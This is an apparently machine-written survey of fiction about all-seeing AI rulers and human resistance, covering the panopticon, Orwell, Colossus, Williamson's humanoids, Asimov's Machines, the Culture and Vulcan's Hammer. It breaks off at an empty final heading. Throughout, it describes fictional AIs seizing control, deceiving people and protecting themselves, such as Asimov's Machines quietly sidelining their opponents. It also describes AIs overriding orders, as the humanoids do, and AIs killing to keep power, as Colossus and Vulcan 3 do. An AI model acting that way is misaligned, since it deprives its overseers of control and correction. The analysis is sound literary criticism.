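# Fiction about all-seeing AI and the chances of human resistance

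## What these stories are, and how their effects are studied

Fiction about all-seeing AI consists of novels, films, television series and written scenarios in which a machine observes and rules everyone, or tries to. Many of its conventions come from an older kind of dystopia in which humans rule, and its most familiar picture of life under constant observation contains no AI.

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a minor official named Winston Smith starts a diary in his London flat. A metal plaque in the wall, the telescreen, broadcasts figures about pig-iron and transmits whatever it picks up in the room. Winston can dim it but cannot switch it off. In most flats the telescreen has a view of the whole room, but his is on the longer wall, and a shallow alcove to one side is out of its view. He sits well back in the alcove, where he can be heard but not seen, writes the date,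 and realises that he is not sure of the year. Keeping a diary is not illegal, because Oceania, the state he lives in, no longer has laws, but he expects to be punished with death or at least twenty-five years in a labour camp.

The stories in this report combine total surveillance with an artificial mind that can use what it sees. Total surveillance means observing everyone, everywhere, all the time, or credibly appearing to. Either element can exist without the other. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers revolt against their masters without first building a system to watch them, while Oceania, in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, relies on human police to watch its citizens. Resistance means any deliberate attempt to evade, limit, bargain with or overthrow the ruling system, so Winston's diary in Orwell's novel counts. A blind spot is something the watching system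 cannot see, understand or reach and that the plot uses, such as the alcove where Winston writes.

### The panopticon

The idea that the threat of being watched can substitute for actual watching is much older than the telescreen. In *Panopticon*, a series of letters he wrote from Russia in 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described an "inspection-house" that his brother had designed. The building is a ring of cells around a central lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open grating on the inner side, so light passes through and anyone in the lodge can see the prisoner. Partitions stop the prisoners from seeing one another. A building 100 feet across would have 48 cells to a storey, and Bentham estimated that six storeys would hold 288 people. He thought one inspector could oversee more prisoners than any single house had ever held.

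Bentham's ideal was to keep every person under the inspector's eye at every instant. Since that is impossible, he thought the next best thing was for each person to have reason to believe he was being watched at every instant, and no way to find out otherwise. Much of his design maintains this uncertainty. Blinds cover the windows of the inspector's lodge, and partitions inside it block light that would reveal whether someone is there. Bentham also proposed a tin speaking-tube from each cell to the lodge, partly so that the inspector would not have to raise his voice to one prisoner and reveal to the others that he was busy.

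Bentham thought that real inspection had to back up the appearance of being watched. In the fifth letter he supposed that a prisoner would try a slight offence, then a larger one if the first went unnoticed, and would soon learn to tell a loose inspection from a strict one. But inspection need not be very frequent to defeat a long plan. If each forbidden act independently has a one in ten chance of being caught, a prisoner will usually get away with a single act, but an escape that takes twenty will go unnoticed only about 12 times in 100 (0.9 to the power of 20). Bentham made the same point about tunnelling through walls, which takes hours or days of uninterrupted work. He added that overpowering a guard takes "an union of hands, and a concert among minds", and prisoners who have never seen one another can manage neither.

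Bentham also wanted the inspectors to be inspected, a part of the plan that dystopian fiction mostly leaves out. The head keeper could see everything his subordinates did, and the prison was to be open to judges, relatives and curious members of the public, who would act as witnesses against a keeper who abused his trust. Bentham offered this as an answer to the old question of who guards the guards. He spent much of the 1790s trying to get a penitentiary built on the plan, but after years of delay the project was rejected.

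The design owes much of its later fame to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose *Discipline & Punish* (1977) treated it as a diagram of a kind of power that could work in any school, factory, hospital or barracks. Such power has to be visible and unverifiable, meaning that the inmate always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is watching him. Surveillance then has a permanent effect even if the watching is intermittent, because the inmate begins to police himself. Foucault also observed that almost anyone could do the watching, from any motive, with the same effect on the inmates. By that reasoning, a machine could do it too.

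Foucault's account of the panopticon is bleak about resistance. He called its effect "a perpetual victory that avoids any physical confrontation", one settled before any contest begins. But he was describing how the design would work if it worked perfectly, and he drew on proposals Bentham wrote to promote a building he hoped to put up. Bentham had no record of inmates to show that the design worked, whereas a storyteller can stipulate that it does.

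### Human rulers: *We* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

*We* (Zamyatin, 1921) set the pattern before Orwell. The novel appeared in English in 1924, but the authorities kept it from Russian readers for many years. Its narrator, D-503, is a mathematician and the builder of the *Integral*, a spacecraft meant to carry the rule of reason to the inhabitants of other planets. He lives under a ruler called the Benefactor in a city of glass and straight lines, where even the apartment blocks are transparent and a force called the Guardians keeps watch. He begins as a believer, and his trouble starts when he discovers that he has a soul.

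*We* has a real opposition movement, called MEPHI, and one of its members, I-330, reveals nothing under torture. According to the plot summary in *Book Reviews/We*, a page on the educational site Wikiversity, the state arrests D-503 and removes his imagination with x-rays, after which he tells the Benefactor everything he knows about the movement. The battle for the city is still going on at the end, and only D-503 gives an assurance that the state will win. A reader may take his confidence as a prediction or as an effect of the operation.

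Orwell had read *We*, and in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* he replaced its glass walls with something closer to Bentham's blinds, which hide the watcher. Nobody in Oceania can tell when or how often the Thought Police are watching through a particular telescreen, and they might be watching everybody all the time. People have to assume that someone hears every sound they make and, except in the dark, sees every movement. This habit has become instinct. Winston puts on a mildly optimistic expression before he turns towards the screen. Now and then the watchers reveal that they are watching, much as Bentham advised. During the morning exercises, the instructress on the screen shouts at Winston by name and number to bend lower.

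Fear isolates people in Oceania, where there are no walls like the panopticon's to separate them. Winston works in a crowded hall, eats in a canteen and joins in the Two Minutes Hate, a daily ritual at which Party members scream at the image of Emmanuel Goldstein, the state's official enemy. Goldstein is supposed to command an underground network, the Brotherhood, and to have written a forbidden book, but people know of both only through rumour, and no ordinary Party member will mention either if he can avoid it. So Winston has to judge from people's faces who might be an ally. As one Hate session ends, he catches the eye of O'Brien, a senior Party man, for a fraction of a second and feels certain that O'Brien is on his side.

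He has misjudged O'Brien, who later receives him as a recruit to the Brotherhood and later still directs his interrogation and torture. Shmoop's *1984 O'Brien Quotes* takes its extracts from these scenes. This false resistance damages hope more than the telescreen. Someone who knows where the camera is can sit in an alcove, but concealment doesn't help people who, like Winston, cannot tell an ally from a policeman. They have no safe way to approach anyone else. A false movement also leads dissenters to come to the police of their own accord.

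In 1989, Harry Strub listed five components of Bentham's prison system and examined how far the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* matches them. *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer* (He, 2025) summarises the five as inspection, certainty of punishment, covert observation, invisible omnipresence and a hierarchical organisation. Oceania fits them well, but its rulers also try to control belief. They rewrite old newspapers and are narrowing the language so that dissent becomes hard to phrase, whereas Bentham's inspector mainly needed his prisoners to behave.

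In a statement shortly after publication, Orwell said he did not believe such a society would necessarily arrive, only that "something resembling it could arrive", and he reminded readers that the book was a satire. He meant it as a warning rather than a prophecy, which gave him good reason to make the defeat at the end complete.

### What changes when the watcher is a machine

Human surveillance takes a lot of labour. If a state gave every citizen a screen and had one person watching each screen around the clock in eight-hour shifts, it would need three watchers per citizen. Even if each watcher could follow thirty screens at once, it would need one watcher for every ten citizens, plus people to check on the watchers. This is why Bentham called constant inspection impossible and why Orwell's characters can only guess how often they are watched. Controlling the past in Orwell's Oceania also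 takes labour. Winston's hall of about fifty clerks is one small part of the Records Department, and other workers track down old newspapers and books to be destroyed.

A machine in fiction removes these limits. It needs no staff, does not tire and can read everything it records. It does not have to bluff, because it can watch everyone, which Bentham's inspector could only appear to do. Secrecy also becomes more useful. A hidden inspector deters nobody, but a machine that can catch every plotter may have little need of deterrence. As He notes, the governing computer in Philip K. Dick's 1960 novel *Vulcan's Hammer* watches through devices the public does not suspect exist. A conversation that meant nothing to anyone when it took place can also become evidence years later, once the system has a reason to search its records for it.

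The loss of the human staff matters for resistance in another way. Every watcher in Oceania is a person who might take a bribe, feel pity, fall asleep or change sides, and Winston's hope in O'Brien is of this kind. When a computer does the watching, as in *Colossus*, where a defence computer seizes control of the people it was built to protect, there may be nobody to win over. But the computer still needs electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people have to supply unless the author gives that work to robots. Much of the plot depends on how far a writer carries the premise that the machine has no human staff.

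Different watchers can have different motives. Orwell's Party wants power for its own sake. In Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1948), robots ordered to keep people from harm scrutinise every human action and forbid whatever might be dangerous, so control can tighten without anyone being cruel or ambitious. The robots make objectors happy by lobotomising them, which is close to what the doctors in *We* do to D-503.

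This kind of surveillance does not require great intelligence. A simple program that continuously searched a very large archive of recordings would be enough to catch Winston at his diary if it could see into the alcove. Many stories add superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A superintelligence could use its observations to predict a conspiracy before the conspirators had met, or to persuade them out of it. It might also play O'Brien's part in thousands of conversations at once. But a system can observe people without understanding them, and plots often depend on this. It may record a joke, a song or an act of loyalty perfectly and still misjudge what people will do because of it.

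Takeover is the transfer of decisive power from humans to an AI system, by force, by bargain or through gradual dependence. The route affects how people can resist. A machine that seizes the missiles in one afternoon is a clear enemy, and people know when the takeover happened. When people hand over one decision after another because the machine decides better, there may be no obvious moment to resist, and by the time somebody thinks of it, the machine may be running the food supply.

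### What the evidence can show

Large claims about the influence of such stories are common and hard to check. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* sold around 50,000 hardbacks in Britain within a year and more than a third of a million copies in the United States. Robert Harris, in a 2009 introduction to Orwell's novel, listed newspapers that were still using "Big Brother", "newspeak" and "doublethink" sixty years on, and concluded that the book "set us on our guard". His examples prove that journalists use the words, but not whether the novel made readers more watchful or merely gave them a vocabulary for a suspicion they already had.

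Close reading shows what a work portrays, and counting across many works shows how common the portrayal is, but neither shows what audiences believe afterwards. A scenario, meaning a story written to argue about what could really happen, is only as strong as its premises, however vividly it is told. Studies of real surveillance show how people behaved under human watchers whose coverage had gaps, so applying them to a perfect machine requires further argument. Surveys can show that people who watch more films about hostile machines fear AI more, but this association may arise because frightened people choose frightening films. The same problem affects cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to recurring media portrayals changes what people believe about the world. Experiments avoid it by assigning people to stories at random, so a reliable difference between the groups must come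 from the story. However, the effects they detect are usually short-term, and a shift in someone's answers an hour after a film may be gone by the following week. Interviews show which stories people use when they talk about AI and how they use them, but are weaker evidence about causes, because people often cannot say where an opinion came from. A case history can trace one story's path into a particular speech or law, but cannot show what would have happened without the story.

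## Stories in which the machine keeps control

In the British writer D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war, and the computer uses them to rule the world. Joseph Sargent filmed the book in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In both versions, the machine still rules at the end. Other writers have imagined machines that keep power by looking after people until they can do nothing for themselves, or by governing so well that few people object.

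### *Colossus*

The takeover begins with a decision meant to be irreversible. In the novel's opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, the chief scientist, Charles Forbin, goes to the White House to report that Colossus is ready. He repeatedly tries to get the President to consider side effects. He recalls an insecticide that killed a mite's natural enemies and left the mite thriving, until the army had to clear thousands of acres with flame-throwers. People could at least withdraw the insecticide, he says, "but this time there is no way of walking back", because the whole point of the project is that nobody can stop it. The President wants to be free of responsibility for millions of lives, and he orders activation in about forty-eight hours. Colossus has already done the final safety check itself, spending three days and nights examining its own workings, because the scientists had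 established that it would do the job better than they could.

The builders make sure no one can switch Colossus off, because if the Americans could, a Soviet agent might manage it too, and the deterrent would be weaker. They put the computer inside the Rocky Mountains, and in the film they give it its own reactor and a radioactive moat. These defences keep the builders out just as well. *Colossus*, an essay on the film on a University of Southern California site, says audiences have to accept this irrevocable control as the premise, and calls the President "bizarrely complacent" about it. The novel gives him a better motive, exhaustion, but the objection still has force. The premise already gives Colossus most of what it needs to keep control.

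The computer's first surprise is an unrequested message, which *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023) quotes: "FLASH THERE IS ANOTHER MECHANISM." The Soviet Union then reveals Guardian, a similar computer, and both machines ask to be connected. They start with simple mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no human knows, too fast for either side to follow. The two leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link.

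The first act of resistance is cutting the link between the machines, which respond by launching a missile at each country. In the novel, they refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give way and the machines destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, the link is restored too late to save a Soviet oil field and a nearby town, and the Soviet government tells the press that a meteorite fell there. The lie protects the government from its own public, but it also helps Colossus, because most people do not yet know there is anything to resist.

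Colossus has no robots and controls people by threatening cities. In the film, it forces Soviet agents to shoot Guardian's designer by threatening Moscow. In the novel, it taps the hotline between Moscow and Washington and monitors Forbin constantly with cameras and microphones. Forbin gets around this by telling Colossus that he needs private time with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages between him and the other scientists. Colossus grants the request. The synopsis in EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* describes the human need for sex as beyond the computer's understanding.

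The conspirators can plan unobserved in the bedroom, but they have to disarm the warheads during routine maintenance in silos that Colossus controls. In the film, the two governments expect to need three years to replace every trigger with a fake. Then Colossus orders them to re-aim their missiles at countries it does not yet rule, and the conspirators celebrate because they can now reach the warheads much sooner. Meanwhile, some programmers try and fail to overload the computer with a doctored test program, and Colossus has them shot. During a worldwide broadcast, it announces that it has been watching the disarmament all along and detonates two missiles, killing thousands. In the novel, it sets off a warhead that the saboteurs have tampered with, then destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

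The plan would have been poor even against a much less watchful machine. If there were a thousand warheads and each replacement had only a one in a hundred chance of being noticed, the whole job would go unnoticed about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Stopping halfway would not have helped much either, because a handful of working missiles is enough to hold several cities hostage. Bentham's argument that even infrequent inspection defeats a long escape applies with more force here, because getting caught meant losing Los Angeles, a far worse penalty than a prisoner faces for tunnelling.

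Colossus presents all this as completing its task. "I will not permit war. It is wasteful and pointless," it says in the film, as quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*. It orders an even larger computer complex, on Crete in the film and on the Isle of Wight in the novel. It also promises to solve famine and disease, and tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" The film ends there, but the novel adds one more word, "Never?"

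Kirkus Reviews (1967) described the result as "man reduced to impotency", and Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* complained that the film lacked an effective ending. The reviewer at the blog Speculiction (2026) at first reacted similarly to the novel, finding the ending so abrupt that he wondered whether it was an ending at all. He then decided that Jones had followed his idea to its logical conclusion, and that thousands of other books had trained him as a reader to expect something else. This is one reader's response, but it suggests that the defeat is striking partly because readers expect a rescue.

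### How Colossus falls, and what follows

Jones wrote a rescue of a kind in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later. The opening pages, printed in BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus*, explain why most people no longer want to be rescued. Colossus has abolished war and famine and moved the labour that once went into armies to reconstruction. It has destroyed one or two centres of resistance with nuclear missiles, and most of mankind approved. It keeps a file on every person. For each birth above its quota, a region must give up one old, incurably sick or insane person "for disposal". The narrator says this was tolerable for people outside those groups.

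A new religion, the Sect, worships Colossus as God. Forbin, now the machine's chief human representative, thinks this is nonsense, but he suspects that Colossus finds the Sect useful. Its members understand human emotion and can spy for Colossus where the computer's judgement is weak. The machine has therefore begun to repair the blind spot Forbin once exploited. It has also learned to give him privacy without being tricked into it, and his new residence has no cameras or microphones.

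A secret group called the Fellowship wants to destroy Colossus. Its leaders are Cleo, Forbin's wife, and Edward Blake, who is in charge of feeding information to the computer. They have access to the machine but don't know how to break it, and they get that knowledge by radio from Martians. The Martians ask for a circuit diagram of an input terminal and a sample of the data that goes into it. The Sect arrests Cleo, and Colossus sends her to a centre where it studies emotion by mistreating people. Forbin, who had accepted Colossus's rule, joins the plot when he learns what is happening to her. He collects a mathematical problem from the Martians, Blake feeds it in, and Colossus starts to make mistakes while talking to Forbin. Before it breaks down, it tries to warn him of a danger from space that it had been preparing to meet.

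In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians demand half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of its people. Blake's group restarts the old Colossus for protection, and Forbin dies destroying the machine that collects the oxygen. Colossus then negotiates a slower and less harmful transfer. According to EBSCO's summary, it will remain humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. In the trilogy, humans beat the machine only with help from minds of comparable power, and then have reason to regret it.

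### Rule by protection and rule by torment

Colossus has to threaten people because they can still disobey. The robots in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) make disobedience practically impossible and never threaten anybody. These humanoids have a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) recounts how an earlier discovery by their inventor, Sledge, set off a war that devastated his home planet, Wing IV, and how he built the humanoids to prevent anything like it happening again.

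The story follows Underhill, who sells an ordinary make of robot in a small town. The humanoids open a showroom there and offer their services free. Each one is a limb of a single brain on Wing IV, which knows whatever any of them perceives. They work inside people's homes, so they can watch them without hidden cameras. Once they have taken over the work of a house, they also remove its dangers, and the list of dangers keeps growing. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* sums up the result as a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". The Directive tells the humanoids to obey people as well as protect them, but they put protection first, so they disregard an order to stop when they judge that stopping would be harmful.

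Sledge has already fled Wing IV after seeing how miserable his creations had made people, but the humanoids spread to other planets after him. In Underhill's town the two men build a device to switch off the Directive from a distance. According to the synopsis in Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the device does not work, and Sledge, who is seriously ill, has to accept the humanoids' medical care. When Underhill visits him in hospital, the humanoids have cured both his illness and his rebelliousness, and they explain that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. On the drive home Underhill assures the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy, because he has seen what happens to people who are not. He sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

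By the end, the humanoids treat opposition as a medical symptom. Colossus at least recognizes its opponents as opponents when it kills them, whereas the humanoids leave Sledge alive and take away his reason for opposing them. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts the humanoids' eagerness to protect people with the older fear that robots would try to destroy their makers, and finds the eagerness a subtler threat. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, likewise reads the story as part of an exchange in which science fiction writers answer one another's stories with their own. The story is also about a badly written instruction. Williamson gives the humanoids no doubt about what counts as harm and gives people no way to amend the Directive, and without those two choices Underhill might have got his job back. Kirkus Reviews found the sequel, the novel *The Humanoids*,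 more hopeful.

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) describes a takeover somewhat like Jones's. The great powers build computers to fight the Third World War, and the machines join into a single mind, AM. But AM has no interest in governing. It hates the people who made it able to think and gave it nothing to do except wage war, and it kills all but five humans. It has kept these five alive for 109 years in its underground complex to torture them. It can always see them, because everywhere they can go is part of it.

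One of the five, Benny, tries to climb out towards the surface, and AM blinds him. The other attempt partly succeeds. AM has starved the group and led them to a store of canned food without giving them anything to open the cans. When hunger drives Benny to attack another survivor, the narrator, Ted, sees that AM's attention is on the fight and that there are icicles within reach. He and Ellen, the only woman in the group, use them to kill the other three, and then Ted kills Ellen. AM can keep people alive indefinitely but cannot bring them back from the dead, so four of its victims have escaped for good. AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that can no longer harm itself.

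AM sees everything but is too slow to stop Ted from killing other captives with an icicle. It is vulnerable because it wants victims, so it loses something whenever one of them dies. The same tactic would have been useless against Colossus, which can shoot hostages and find others, and the humanoids would have taken the icicles away. The killings count as a victory in Ellison's story only because he leaves his characters no better one.

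### Machines that most people accept

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four computers called the Machines, one for each Region of the world, plan the global economy in the mid-twenty-first century. They have no cameras or missiles. Managers supply the data, and the Machines calculate what each industry should do. They obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. War and unemployment have largely disappeared.

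Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries when small errors appear. A steel industry produces too much, and work on a canal in Mexico falls behind. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines and has members in important positions. He reasons that they could discredit the whole system by ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, a specialist in the psychology of robots, tells him that such resistance cannot work, because any departure from the instructions becomes part of the data for the next calculation. If a manager always produces a tenth less than he is told to, a Machine that needs 900 tons from him will tell him to produce 1,000.

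Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Each error slightly damages the career of someone who opposes them, just enough to move him away from power. She thinks they have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and must therefore protect themselves, because humanity would be worse off without them. Their opponents will probably blame bad luck. Because they do not know that anyone has acted against them, they have no grievance to organise around, and their defeat is quieter than any in *Colossus*.

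Byerley finds the idea horrible, but Calvin finds it wonderful. She argues that human beings never controlled their own future anyway. They used to be at the mercy of economic forces and wars that nobody understood, and now the Machines understand those forces and mean well. Her argument is serious, but the story gives no independent check on it. The Machines have refused to explain the errors, so Calvin infers her explanation from their First Law and from the fact that the people who suffered were their opponents. If the Machines were wrong about what is good for humanity, Byerley would see the same evidence.

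In *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), by the American novelist Neal Shusterman, an artificial mind called the Thunderhead watches people openly. It grew out of the digital cloud, replaced the world's governments, and ended poverty, disease and almost all natural death. It has cameras nearly everywhere and tiny machines in people's blood. Most people trust it, and it talks to anyone who wants to talk. The scythes are outside its control. These human officials choose people and kill them to limit the population, and the Thunderhead may not interfere with them or even speak to them.

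The Thunderhead's important blind spot is legal. It sees the scythes become corrupt but considers itself bound not to act. At the end of the second novel, a faction of scythes sinks the island city where their leaders meet, and the Thunderhead can do nothing to save the people there. It then declares everyone on Earth except one young man, Greyson Tolliver, "unsavory", a label for troublemakers it will not speak to. The second novel also reveals an actual gap in its sight, a Pacific atoll that the first scythes hid from it.

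Shusterman makes a strong case for the machine by having the scythes, the humans it leaves alone, commit the worst crimes. Unlike the scythes, the Thunderhead keeps its promises even when breaking them would save lives, but only its own scruples make it do so. When it falls silent, people who have asked it for advice all their lives are bereft, even though it has not attacked anyone and still keeps essential services running.

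### The dispute over the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described a society, the Culture, in which machines far cleverer than people run nearly everything and few people object. He called it "a group-civilisation formed from seven or eight humanoid species" in *A few notes on The Culture*. Its founders lived on ships and space habitats and formed an alliance some nine thousand years ago to stay independent of nation-states and commercial powers. Artificial intelligences called Minds now run the ships and habitats. People have no takeover to resist in this account, because they and the machines left the old states together.

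Readers who think the Culture is a good society can point out that nobody has to work, money does not exist, and people live as long as they like. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A reread of Consider Phlebas* (2025), it has no laws, only reputation and consensus, though a drone may follow somebody who proves dangerous and stop them hurting anyone. The Minds have a strong taboo against reading people's thoughts, and in *Excession* (1996) the other ships shun one that does it. People can also leave. The Culture is one of many civilisations in the novels, according to The New Atlantis (2009), and in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) a faction that opposes a war breaks away. Banks answered "Good grief yes" when CNN asked whether he would like to live there, and the essay *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) also praises the Culture.

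The opposing case appears in the novels themselves, where the Culture's enemies call its humans pets or parasites. Daily Kos' *Iain M. Banks* (2013) wondered whether the humans were partners, friends or "beloved pets" of machines on which they absolutely depended. The fullest version is *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), an essay on the blog Boris the Brave. It describes itself as an "oppositional reading", which deliberately interprets the books against their obvious meaning, and accepts the citizens' claims about their society only when events in the novels confirm them.

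The essay's argument starts from how alike the Culture's citizens are. It puts their number at about a hundred thousand times Earth's present population, so a trait found in one person in a trillion would still turn up in roughly 800 people. Yet the novels show no sociopaths among them, and the Culture has to recruit one from outside when it needs one. Nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology would allow it. The essay infers that the Minds must shape or block such wishes, perhaps through propaganda but more probably through genetic changes. It adds that the founding Minds' values have been locked in, so the humans, who are "closer to pets than independent agents", have no real influence.

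This essay never uses the phrase "surveillance state", which some people apply to the Culture. Its closest remark is that the Minds keep their rule through "physical strength and monitoring", which in context refers to other Minds that might rebel. *The Player of Games* (1988) offers better evidence for that description. Gurgeh, a famous player of board games, lets a drone help him cheat, and the drone uses a recording of this to blackmail him into taking a dangerous mission abroad. At the end the reader learns that the drone was working for the Culture's secret service. The recording ruins nobody's life, and Gurgeh comes home, but machines that claim to respect his freedom have used surveillance to direct him.

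The essay's weakest step is inferring facts about the Culture from what Banks left out. He wrote a small number of novels about a few unusual people, so the absence of clone armies from the plots may reflect only his interests. The author rules out this explanation in a footnote by choosing to treat everything as a fact about the fictional world. One commenter cited *Look to Windward* (2000), in which two groups argue for centuries over a huge cable-car system, as a sign that citizens still differ. Another could not find a ship that the essay had mentioned, and the author deleted the line and admitted that an AI tool had invented the ship.

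These objections weaken the charge about power less than the charge about surveillance. Readers can doubt that the Minds manipulate everybody and still see that no human in the Culture could stop them from doing so. Banks's defenders can reply that the Minds have behaved well for thousands of years, which is a good reason to trust them. But the humans' safety still depends on what the Minds want, just as the safety of people under the Thunderhead depends on what it wants.

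### Force, dependence and consent

Force suppresses resistance by making each act too dangerous, but it doesn't remove the wish to resist. Forbin keeps plotting after the missile launches. A ruler like Colossus therefore has to keep watching and punishing people, and it remains vulnerable to anyone who can disable its one weapon. If the saboteurs had replaced the triggers in time, Colossus would have lost its power within a day, because most people would still have known how to live without it.

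Dependence on the machine makes resistance impossible, even where people are unhappy. Underhill still wants his freedom at the end of the story, but he has no work and no tools, and his only ally has forgotten that they were allies. Breaking the machine may also hurt the people who break it. After Colossus falls in Jones's second novel, Forbin has to hold the world government together by bluffing, and his friends soon try to switch the computer back on.

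Consent is harder to judge, because a machine with enough power can produce it. The humanoids get Sledge's consent by surgery. Asimov's Machines keep people's consent by sidelining objectors before they can persuade others, so the general contentment that Byerley sees proves little. Consent would count for more if people could find out what the machine was doing, argue against it and leave. The Culture does fairly well by that standard, apart from the blackmail of Gurgeh. People can't leave the Thunderhead's control, because it rules the whole Earth.

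A ruler that takes power by force can later rule by consent. Colossus begins by holding hostages, but within five years it is running the world's economy and pilgrims are arriving by hovercraft. Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother at the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* only after months of torture, but no one is tortured into joining the Sect that worships Colossus. Its members have seen famine and war disappear. They have also seen what happened to Los Angeles, and Jones does not say how many of them would worship Colossus if it had no missiles.

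## Stories in which people defeat the machine

Colossus keeps control because disarming it would take years of undetected work. Writers who let the humans win usually give the machine a weakness that Colossus lacks. It may have a blind spot, or an insider may turn against it. People may get help from a rival machine or gain physical access to the hardware. They may also use a contradiction, a statement or question that the machine cannot process without breaking down. Any of these is more convincing if it fits the powers the author has already given the machine.

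### *Vulcan's Hammer*

Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) takes place in 2029. According to Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick*, an atomic war ended in 1992, and a year later seventy nations decided they could not trust human beings to run their own affairs. They put a computer, Vulcan 3, in charge. Unity, a world organisation based in Geneva, carries out its policies. Earlier computers in the series had only given advice, but the agreement quoted in the article gave the machines "absolute power over the national governments" in top-level policy.

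Vulcan 3 sits underground and at first learns about the world only from Jason Dill, Unity's managing director. No one else is allowed to communicate with it, and The World Dick Made's *Vulcan's Hammer* compares Dill to a high priest with sole permission to talk to God. The other directors have to send their questions through him on forms. William Barris, the director for North America, has asked about the Healers, a rebel movement that wants to return government to people. He gets no answer and begins to wonder whether Dill is withholding the replies.

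Dill is keeping information from Vulcan 3 on the advice of Vulcan 2, an older machine he still consults in private. Vulcan 2 has reasoned that its successor will develop something like a living creature's drive to survive, and it fears that Vulcan 3 would order a mass execution if it learned of the Healers. But Vulcan 3 notices that data are missing, infers from general principles of history that a conflict must be developing, and builds its own means of finding out more.

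These are the hammers of the title, small flying machines that Barris calls "mobile data-collecting units". One follows Dill down a dark corridor after a visit to Vulcan 2, and he wonders whether the rustling he hears is a trapped bat or bird. Vulcan 3 later turns the hammers into weapons. They kill a schoolteacher, destroy Vulcan 2 and try to kill Father Fields, the Healers' leader.

Barris has the wreckage of Vulcan 2 flown to New York for repair, and he learns from Vulcan 2's findings that Vulcan 3 is, in effect, alive. At a meeting in Geneva, Dill is charged with treason for withholding the data, and he dies in the fighting that follows. The directors split, and some side with the Healers. Barris escapes and plans an attack with Fields, using three fast military cruisers and a hundred picked men. He expects the first ten minutes inside the fortress to decide the outcome. Vulcan 3 sends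 out a swarm of hammers, but the attackers reach the lowest level and destroy the computer with a bomb.

The best reason to believe the attack could work is its speed. Fields says earlier in the novel that his side needs no luck, only speed. Unlike the conspiracy in *Colossus*, a ten-minute raid does not need years of secrecy. It can succeed even if the enemy sees it coming, as long as he cannot respond in time.

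Vulcan 3 can respond in time, however, and the novel doesn't explain well why its response fails. The hammers are extremely fast and have already killed people and wrecked a computer. Fantasy Literature found the ending "a tad rushed" and the descriptions of the bunker vague, so a reader has little idea how hard it should be to enter. The same review quotes Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin, who called the last battle "a scene that defines anticlimax". Reviews from My Couch's *PKD predates 'Terminator' with 'Vulcan's Hammer' (1960)* called it "logistically ridiculous", because bureaucrats move soldiers about like pawns on a chessboard. The novel grew out of a story Dick had published in a magazine in 1956, whose ending he called "terrible" in a letter to his agent in January 1960. He rewrote the story as a novel that spring, but these reviewers were evidently still dissatisfied with the ending.

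The events leading up to the raid are more convincing than the raid. Vulcan 3 loses because it has been killing people and because the officials who run the world for it change sides. Reviews from My Couch points out that Barris at first refuses to join the Healers because they are killers. A mob murders a Unity employee in the first chapter. Unity's officials therefore have a reason to stay loyal, but they lose it when Vulcan 3 kills more people than the Healers do. By the time Vulcan 3 shows its strength openly, the officials and the Healers, who had been enemies, have a shared reason to fight it.

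He describes Vulcan 3 as all-seeing and all-knowing, which is hard to reconcile with this plot. His evidence is a passage in which Barris decides to "act with the most pessimistic premise in mind" and assume that the computer has worked everything out. That is a sensible precaution, but it does not prove that the computer has done so. If Vulcan 3 had seen everything from the start, Dill could not have hidden a mass movement from it, and it would not have needed the hammers. By the time its surveillance begins, the Healers already have many followers and a leader who, according to the opening chapter as Barnes & Noble prints it, is an electrician and a "top-grade turret-wiring expert".

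Accounts of the novel also disagree about who started the Healers. Fantasy Literature calls Fields the movement's creator, and The World Dick Made calls him one of its founders, but in He's account Vulcan 2 set it up to challenge Vulcan 3. These versions may be compatible, since Vulcan 2 would have needed a person to recruit members. But if the older machine had the idea, the movement to free people from machines began as one computer's defence against another.

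He concludes that human resistance to an AI takeover "is not futile" in Dick's novel, but adds that defeating one AI "does not assure victory", because people may build more advanced ones. He also offers a narrative explanation for the win, fitting the plot to a sequence described by the media scholar John Fiske, in which hero and villain meet, the hero suffers a setback, the villain loses and order returns. The hero and villain in that sequence are equals, but Dill has earlier recognised that Vulcan 3 has a greater mind than any group of men. A hundred men still defeat it, partly because adventure stories usually end with the villain's defeat.

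### A question the computer cannot answer

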